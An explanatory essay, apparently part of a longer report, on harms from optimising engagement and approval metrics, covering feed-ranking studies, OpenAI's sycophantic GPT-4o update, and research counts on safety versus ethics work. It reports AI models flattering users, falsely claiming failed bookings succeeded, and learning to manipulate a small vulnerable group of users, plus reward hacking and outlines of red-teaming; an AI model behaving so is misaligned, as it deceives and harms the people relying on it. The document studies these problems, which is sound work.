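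More recent work suggests that some kinds of engagement are worse proxies than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and compared each person's ranking with the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30. The algorithm's choices among those posts scored −0.15, so it tended to promote values that the user ranked low. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

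Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this mismatch. Posts that users reposted or favourited usually fitted their values. Posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. Replies are rare, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. An algorithm that treats critical replies as a sign of interest will show people more posts they disagree with. If that is the cause, X could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight. But the evidence is thin because it rests on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say only an experiment could test the explanation properly.

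### Whether feeds change political attitudes

A feed could be full of angry posts without changing anyone's mind. During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta to test whether the feeds on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected users' attitudes. They moved some consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

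Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, describes two related experiments. One reduced posts from like-minded sources, the other reduced reshared posts, and neither changed political attitudes.

Meta's involvement is an obvious reason for suspicion, but its control over the research was fairly limited. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University. A more specific objection is that the experiment compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that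 showed less misinformation than usual. After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to reduce false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the group that kept the algorithmic feed. This weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from misinformation, though how it affects the attitude results is less certain.

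Another possible reason nothing changed is that the users who moved to the newest-first feed had already been using the algorithm, which may have affected them before the experiment began. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by moving people in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, without any help from X.

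About a quarter of the participants had been using the newest-first feed. Among them, those who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

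Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists and that users kept following them after it was switched off, which is a likely reason for the difference. This would also explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, although people who had already chosen the newest-first feed may differ in other ways from people who had kept the default.

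It isn't clear that this is a harm caused by optimising a metric. A move towards conservative opinions is a harm only to someone who thinks those opinions are wrong, and the experiment does not show that X's algorithm promotes conservative posts because they get more engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also found partisan differences in what TikTok recommended, but the study used test accounts, so it could not measure changes in users' opinions.

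Gauthier and colleagues agree with the Meta studies on polarisation. Switching the algorithm on or off changed neither people's party loyalties nor their hostility towards the other party.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed partisan hostility by altering people's feeds. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

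People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The estimates are uncertain, since the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Users also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but the emotional effects had gone by the final survey.

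This is good evidence that hostile posts affect people, at least for a few days, but weaker evidence against using engagement as a metric. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that optimises for engagement would therefore show more political posts, including hostile ones, without favouring the hostile ones over the moderate ones. The audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that Twitter's algorithm did favour hostile posts, since the political tweets it chose were angrier and more hostile than the newest ones.

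The best-supported harm from ranking is therefore that it makes the feed itself worse, as on Twitter, where the algorithm showed people angrier political posts than they wanted. The evidence that such posts make people like their opponents less is reasonable but mostly short-term. Whether engagement ranking makes a country more polarised over the years remains disputed. None of these experiments could settle it, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else went on writing posts for the old algorithm. If people write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, a user who switches to the newest-first feed will still see those posts.

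No single change has fixed ranking the way a new label improved the health-care score. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant fall in time spent, reposts or favourites when they ranked hostile posts lower, which suggests that a platform could do the same without losing much engagement. Many platforms already ask users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed this can help keep users. But survey answers are scarce, and ranking still relies mainly on engagement.

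### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat assistants also learn from what users do. In spring 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI described the episode first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in far more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

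OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, using ratings as a proxy for whether answers had helped. OpenAI thought the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

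The full update also got generally good results on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Before each release, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to the new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

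OpenAI launched an update with good metrics after considering whether to hold it back because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

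OpenAI's explanation is close to what Gao and colleagues found with their imitation judges. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made things worse because users can prefer agreeable answers. Its first, simpler account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not describe a test in either account that removed only the thumbs signal, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause. OpenAI also did not report in either account how many people the update harmed, or how badly.

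The reason OpenAI missed the problem is better documented, because it concerns the company's own procedures. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Its launch-blocking evaluations were, by its own description, "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception too, but had used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

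So OpenAI had a formal way to stop a model that helped criminals, and only a few people's impressions to set against a model that flattered its users. It promised to change this. It said that it would:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good
- add tests for sycophancy to the process before release
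- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first
- revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI made these promises a few days after the event, so they show what it thought at the time had gone wrong, but they are not evidence of how it has tested models since. The immediate fix was to go back to the old version, which is easy if a company notices the problem within days. The problem would be much harder to notice if a model became slightly more flattering with each update.

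### Training models to win approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell from its account how much the ratings mattered. Experiments can isolate the effect of training for approval, but so far they have mostly used simulated people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by language models and collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. They trained Llama on these ratings, then repeated the process with more users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

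The model learned different behaviour depending on what users rewarded. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal and gave supportive replies good ratings, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, it had to book flights and other tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. They gave honest error reports bad ratings, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

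In these settings, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. They therefore ran a version in which only some users would. These users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. A company that checked only average behaviour or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this.

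The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. This matters for OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy, because a model may pass a general test of flattery and still mislead the few users who reward it for doing so.

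The experiment shows that training on ratings can cause manipulation when some users reward it. It doesn't show how many real users would reward it, or whether a large commercial model with several reward signals would behave the same way. The simulated users' backgrounds may also have made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than real vulnerable users would be. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users reward manipulation, and that seems plausible.

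In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models, again in simulations, to compete for an audience's approval in selling products, winning votes and attracting engagement on social media.

| What the models competed for | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
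| Engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less honest even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so their importance depends on how common each behaviour was before. A rise of 188.6% could mean that disinformation went from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 10 to about 29. Populist rhetoric is also not always harmful. But the pattern resembles that in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and in both cases nobody asked the models to deceive anyone.

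### What flattery does to people

Experiments with simulated users can show what a model learns to do, but not whether its behaviour causes real people to lose money or fall out with friends. To find out how flattery affects people, researchers have to randomly assign them to flattering or less flattering chatbots.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments with about 1,600 participants in all. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

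Because the researchers assigned people at random, the flattery caused these differences. Users also gave higher ratings to the version that made them less willing to make up with the other person, which supports the central claim about the metric. However, the experiments measured only what people said they intended to do soon afterwards. Someone who leaves a conversation feeling wronged may still ring her sister the following week to make up. The experiments were also too short to show what months of daily flattery would do.

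Surveys of people who already use chatbots heavily can cover longer periods, but they have the same weakness as the early research on angry posts. If heavy users are lonelier, chatbots may have made them so, or lonely people may be more likely to talk to chatbots.

In the most serious claims, relatives of people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and other chatbot makers, alleging that chatbots encouraged or contributed to the deaths. A complaint gives only one side's case, but the conversations it quotes can establish what a chatbot wrote, and some may well show that a company's safeguards failed. It is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived if they had talked to a less agreeable chatbot, or to none, and no ethical experiment could test this directly.

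## Whether these harms are studied and tested less than misuse

OpenAI admitted that its launch tests in April 2025 were mostly about malicious users, and critics say much the same of AI safety work in general. They claim that researchers publish fewer papers on metric-driven harm than on misuse, that companies have fewer tests for it that can stop a release, and that it gets less attention than its share of actual harm warrants. Each claim needs its own evidence, because researchers can study a problem for years without their work ever delaying a release.

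### Counting papers

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, examines whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second pass removed papers in which safety was a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers.

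Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because leading developers use it in their policies on which risks require action. The table groups the papers by main subject.

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How models work inside (interpretability) | 761 | 34.9% |
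| Attacking models on purpose to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Training models to behave as people want (alignment training) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Supervising systems whose work is hard to check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 209 | 9.6% |

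The second-to-last row shows the 28 papers that Silva and Oduro count as research on catastrophic risk. Only one is mainly about biological risk, which is evidence against the view that safety researchers neglect flattery because they are busy with bioweapons. Less dramatic forms of misuse appear more often. Red-teaming and resistance to hostile inputs together account for 549 papers, about a quarter of the total, and much of that work probably concerns people who try to get round a model's restrictions.

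None of the study's 19 safety subjects covers only metric-driven harm. The closest is alignment training, which includes work on reward signals. But a paper proposing a more efficient way to train on human ratings would count there even if it didn't consider flattery. The figures therefore don't measure how many papers deal with metric-driven harm, and they only roughly measure how many deal with misuse.

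About 37% of the safety papers described no harm in their abstracts. Only 11.3% had even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. General references to "harmful content" or catastrophe did not count. That 11.3% share barely changed as the number of safety papers published each year grew from 34 to 1,282. A paper that doesn't mention harm may still help to prevent it. For example, a better way of seeing inside models might well help researchers to detect flattery.

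The safety papers' methods are more revealing than their subjects. Almost all the papers (93.8%) relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. A researcher can show from a transcript alone that a model gives dangerous instructions. But showing that a feed makes people angrier, or that a flattering chatbot leaves them less willing to repair a friendship, requires studying those people. Whatever researchers' priorities, the safety research published at these conferences is therefore much better equipped to find misuse than metric-driven harm.

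The study covers only titles and abstracts, and it omits journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. Silva and Oduro also tried a second language model on a sample. Its labels matched the first model's 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned social harm. After correcting for chance, the labels matched much less on whether safety was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, so the total of 2,182 is less reliable than the percentages.

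How much work counts as safety research also depends heavily on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro, one that includes the general reliability of AI systems. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety research, and in their first pass agreed on only 27.3% of them.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses finer categories, which help a little. It covers 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, accountability and other social effects of AI. One author read every title and abstract and labelled each paper with up to three risks it addressed.

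| Risk label | Times used |
|---|---|
| More effective and new ways of cyberattacks | 40 |
| Design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Polarisation and echo chambers | 19 |
| Emotional dependency and one-sided relationships with AI | 17 |
| Side effects of greedy agent behaviour | 13 |

On this evidence, researchers have written about emotional dependency nearly as often as about weapons design. But the labels do not allow a fair comparison between metric-driven harm and misuse, because jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and sycophancy each have a separate label, and polarisation may have causes other than ranking by engagement. Anyone who wanted a total for metric-driven harm would have to reread the papers and check whether the harm in each came from a system that was succeeding at its target.

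An earlier review by the same pair, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023. Adversarial attacks were only the sixth most common of its eight types of risk. The most common was problems with noisy or unusual data, which can occur without a malicious user or a badly chosen metric. Two of the most influential papers in the third most common type, "system misspecification", are about making models forget data and retraining them quickly, although the name suggests metric-driven harm.

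So the first claim is unproven. Nobody has counted the two kinds of harm in the same way, and the most comparable counts do not show a large gap between emotional dependency and the most feared kinds of misuse.

### What companies publish

Conference papers may be weak evidence about the companies that build the most widely used systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but sorted them by the technique under study, so it cannot show which harms the companies had in mind.

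Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closer. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (those three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They then searched the titles and abstracts for groups of words, one of which covered sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

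The search found 6 company papers and 16 university papers, with each institution credited only for its share of a paper's authors. Strauss and colleagues add that none of the papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Counted the same way, companies published 1,527 papers overall and universities 3,578, so both groups gave the subject a similar share of their papers, about 0.4%.

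A keyword search can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. The paper by Gao and colleagues on over-optimised reward models is about this problem, but its title contains none of the search terms. "Persuasion" would match a paper on propagandists who use chatbots, which is misuse. The search also had no group of terms for weapons or hacking, so it gives no misuse total to compare with the 6 and the 16. It ended in March 2025, a month before the flattering version of GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether that episode changed what companies publish.

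Strauss and colleagues also complain that companies' disclosures of risks from products already in use deal almost entirely with malicious use and leave out commercial uses that may do as much damage. One of their examples is a report in which Anthropic described customers who had used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts.

This pattern is unsurprising because the companies best placed to measure metric-driven harm have the least reason to publish what they find. A company looks vigilant when it catches a fraudster, but if it documents its own product manipulating customers, it creates evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues argue that this is why companies keep detailed usage records to themselves. Outsiders have only the incidents that reach the press and a few collections of old conversations.

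### Tests that can stop a release

Leading developers publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks or responsible scaling policies, that define when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection or to be held back. According to Silva and Oduro, these policies differ in name and structure but focus on the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control over an AI system. Each danger has a threshold at which the company must act.

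The weapons and cyber thresholds are mainly about misuse. Loss of control is a kind of misalignment, so risks other than misuse can also stop a release. An extreme case of metric-driven harm might count as loss of control if a system resisted correction to keep its score high. But none of the three thresholds covers a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions, however many people it affects.

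Most of the frameworks also lack a threshold for discrimination. If a new model repeated the racial bias of the health-care score, most of the frameworks would not require the company to act. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use". That phrase could include much metric-driven harm, and its inclusion shows that companies can write such provisions.

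A framework is only part of what a company does before a launch, though. Developers also publish system cards, which report how a new model did on many tests, and a poor result on some of those tests may have no consequences. A company might therefore not test for a model's tendency to flatter users or foster emotional reliance, might test for it and only report the result, or might hold back a model that did badly.

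OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. It later promised to let such problems block a launch, but it can do so outside the framework that sets its thresholds for catastrophic harm. A reader who checked only those thresholds would not learn whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

The second claim is therefore well supported for published thresholds, which cover the worst kinds of misuse and omit most metric-driven harm. It is less certain for companies' other launch rules, because the survey of frameworks does not separate tests that block a release from tests that companies only report.

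A shortage of tests is probably not the main reason for the difference, at least for AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates how thoroughly existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) cover each type of risk. It gives a rating of "moderate" both to direct misuse and to the category that contains specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated target in a way its designers did not want. These ratings do not show that chatbot benchmarks cover the two equally, because an agent that cheats on a task is very different from a companion app that keeps a lonely user talking late into the night. Even where a test exists, a company still has to decide whether failing it matters.

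### What the incident records show

The third claim compares attention with actual harm, and here the best-known figures point the other way. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared three lists:

- Harm that has occurred, from 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports.
- Risks that researchers describe, from the AI Risk Repository, which had by then grown to 967 entries.
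- Risks that developers describe, from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a document that explains what a model does and what its limits are.

They sorted all three lists into the same seven categories. The table shows four of them, as percentages of each list.

| Category | Recorded incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
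| Malicious use | over 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Malicious use makes up a larger share of the incidents than of either list of risks. Most of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for 15% of all incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to trick immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Overreliance, the category that best fits a person who trusts a flattering chatbot, accounts for 2% of incidents but 7% of researchers' risks. Rao and colleagues conclude that experts have a blind spot for malicious use, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics say.

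The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 17% is a share of entries in a repository of risk classifications, not a measure of how many people work on malicious use or how much funding they have. An entry may correspond to the work of many laboratories or none. The developers' figure of 4% covers only the minority who wrote or copied something about risk. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, about 85% said nothing substantial in it, usually because the author had left the standard template unfilled.

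Overreliance is also a poor stand-in for metric-driven harm. The health-care score would probably be classed as discrimination, which accounts for 27% of incidents. A feed that spreads falsehoods because they attract clicks might be classed as misinformation. If one in five of the discrimination incidents came from a badly chosen target, they alone would add more than five percentage points to metric-driven harm's share of incidents. The true figure is unknown because incidents are categorised by what went wrong, not by whether a metric caused it.

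There is also some doubt about the sorting, because a language model assigned the incidents to categories. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the researchers' hand-sorted list, its categories matched the human ones 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches were entries that the model had put under malicious use, misinformation or system failures. Rao and colleagues point out that many of these entries fit more than one category, but the 22% could still be a few points too high.

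### Why harm can go unrecorded

An incident database can record only what somebody notices, blames on AI and reports. Fraud often meets these conditions, because the victim knows that the money has gone and the police may become involved. A fake video of a politician makes a good news story. The woman who invested in her brother-in-law's restaurant also knows that she lost her savings, but she will probably blame the restaurant rather than AI, so a database is unlikely to record her loss.

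Other metric-driven harm is invisible even to the people it affects. A Black patient left out of a programme because of the health-care score had no way of knowing that an equally ill White patient had a higher score. Users of X whose feelings towards the other party cooled by two or three degrees could not have reported this either, since they did not know how they would have felt with a different feed. Rao and colleagues similarly think that the social and economic effects of AI appear less often in the news because they are slower and harder to trace.

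A percentage of incidents is also a poor measure of how many people suffered or how badly. A faulty score that misjudges patients in dozens of hospitals could be one entry, the same as a fake video that fools three people.

These gaps make it unsafe to conclude from the database that metric-driven harm is rare, but they don't show that it is enormous either. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and flattery costs one user in 10,000 $1,000 a year. Then 50,000 people lose a total of $50 million a year. If flattery costs only one user in 10 million the same amount, 50 people lose a total of $50,000. The incident database could have no entries in either case, so the lack of entries is no reason to prefer the larger figure.

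Misuse also goes unrecorded. People who fall for a scam may be too embarrassed to report it, firms may hide a break-in from their customers, and victims often can't tell whether the criminal used AI. Rao and colleagues also warn that the database may reflect press biases, which could exaggerate harms that make vivid stories. Correcting for these problems could raise or lower the share of either kind of harm.

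Experiments and audits are a better guide than the absence of reports because they test for the harm directly. Their results so far are clear for the health-care score but much less clear for the effect of feeds on political attitudes. Nobody has measured what share of actual harm is metric-driven, so the claim that such harm gets less attention than its share can be neither confirmed nor dismissed.

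### The same work under other names

The best reply to the critics is that they overlook much of the research on metric-driven harm because it comes from people who would not call it AI safety. These researchers work in fairness, recommender systems, human-computer interaction or the social sciences, and they produced most of the evidence on deployed systems in the previous section.

Silva and Oduro name the health-care study, for example, among the work on deployed systems from which AI ethics grew. It appeared in the journal *Science*, so it isn't in their count of conference papers. Had it appeared at one of the ten conferences, they would have classed it under their definitions as ethics, which has 4,226 papers, nearly twice as many as safety. Of the ethics papers, 1,778 are about fairness and discrimination. In the other large sample, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the label for biased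 automated decisions 843 times, far more often than any label in the table above.

Not all of the fairness literature is about metric-driven harm. A face-recognition system that works badly on dark skin because it was trained mostly on pale faces is unfair, but it is failing to meet its target, not meeting a bad one. Still, a fraction of the fairness literature would outnumber the 28 safety papers on catastrophic risk. Counting only papers with "safety" in the abstract will miss most of the work on metric-driven harm.

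AI safety researchers have also studied the mechanism, using their own terms, such as reward hacking, specification gaming and over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' curves and Williams and colleagues' study of manipulative chatbots are both examples of this research.

Research on these harms is split between AI safety and AI ethics, which is a difficulty because the two fields rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and only 609 were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other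 field.

This separation makes metric-driven harm harder to study, because the work requires expertise from both sides. Safety researchers know how training on a reward signal changes a model, while researchers in ethics and the social sciences more often study the people affected by the model. Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers were about nine times as likely as safety papers to use data from participants, though only 9.8% of ethics papers did so. A study that trained a chatbot on ratings and then followed its users for a year would need both kinds of skill.

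### Who neglects what

Some groups neglect these harms much more than others. The neglect is clearest in developers' published frameworks, which commit companies to act on weapons, hacking and loss of control but, with few exceptions, contain no equivalent for harm that an ordinary product does to ordinary users. It is also fairly clear in companies' public reporting, where they are more willing to describe criminals among their customers than damage from pursuing their own targets.

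Academic safety researchers neglect effects on people more than they neglect any particular cause of harm. Their studies of jailbreaks seldom count the resulting victims, and their studies of reward signals seldom measure what happens to users. Ethics researchers pay more attention to effects on people but neglect malicious use. On Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics list, all the labels for malicious use, from deepfakes to incitement, came up 33 times in total, while biased decisions alone came up 843 times. Developers who post models on Hugging Face say little about either malicious use or overreliance.

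Researchers studying metric-driven harm mostly lack data, so more papers of the usual kind would do little to help. Companies already hold records of which answers users rewarded, how long they stayed and whether they came back. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited samples of these records and accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for those who take part. The same records would help establish how common misuse is, so both sides of the argument could support the proposal without first agreeing on which harm is larger.

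## Whether misuse is easier to reduce

Developers' published frameworks commit them to act on weapons and hacking, but few cover anything like flattery. There may be a good reason for this, because it makes sense to work first on harms that one knows how to reduce. The argument that misuse is such a harm has three premises:

- There is an adversary, so a developer can ask who might want to do damage and what he would need.
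- The adversary needs a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, and a developer can test a model for it before release.
- The developer controls access. It can train the model to refuse, monitor what users ask for and close accounts.

Metric-driven harm seems to lack all of these features. Nobody in the restaurant case wanted the woman to lose money. The harm came from ordinary conversation, not from a dangerous skill, and closing her account would not have helped much.

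Societies also have long experience of stopping people who intend harm. Shah and colleagues point out that institutions such as the police and the law make attacks harder to carry out and less attractive to attempt. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster, but it doesn't change the reward signal that leads an AI system to cause harm.

### From a threat to a release decision

Developers also have a procedure for dealing with misuse. Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's version, which starts with a possible attack and ends with an argument about whether a model is safe enough to release.

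The procedure begins with a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of person could do serious damage with help from AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a classic definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A threat model for biology might describe an amateur who wants to make a dangerous virus, the steps at which he would probably fail, and the estimated damage if he succeeded. Analysts can then ask which of those steps a chatbot would make easier.

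The next step is a capability evaluation. Nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot helps an amateur build a weapon, so evaluators use safer tasks that require similar knowledge or skill. Some tasks are exam questions, and others are done by volunteers in trials. The trials measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools already available.

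The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and some with the internet alone. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, so the result covers only one step of the threat model.

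The developer also has to decide how much uplift is too much. Shah and colleagues place the threshold where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. They admit that turning this definition into a test score takes an enormous amount of work. Because developers can't run the tests constantly, they set the pass mark some way below the threshold to give themselves time to prepare.

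A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and protect the model from theft. Removing the dangerous knowledge altogether would be better, but Shah and colleagues say researchers have not yet found a reliable way to do this.

Red-teamers then try to defeat the safeguards. A real attacker may spend much longer trying than red-teamers can, so the developer gives the red-teamers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping red-teamers separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may miss the same weaknesses in testing that they missed in design.

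Finally, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. If the model did badly on the capability evaluation, the developer can argue that it cannot cause the harm. Otherwise, the developer must argue that the safeguards are strong enough. Shah and colleagues concede that, although red-teaming currently shows how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

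### Harms that do not fit the procedure

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their programme because each often needs its own remedy and a developer can do little about it alone. The remedy may require new norms or institutions, and people may first have to agree politically on what would count as a solution. Training a model to refuse help with hacking works in much the same way whoever the hacker is, but a remedy for lonely users of companion apps would do nothing for writers who have lost work to chatbots.

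This is a reasonable limit for a technical programme, but it still leaves some metric-driven harm in scope. Shah and colleagues class flattery and biased loan decisions as misalignment, which they try to reduce. They also limit the programme to severe harm, partly because nobody can wait for a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent it. Less severe harms are easier to deal with in this respect. A company can learn about flattery, for example, by releasing a model to a few thousand people and seeing what happens.

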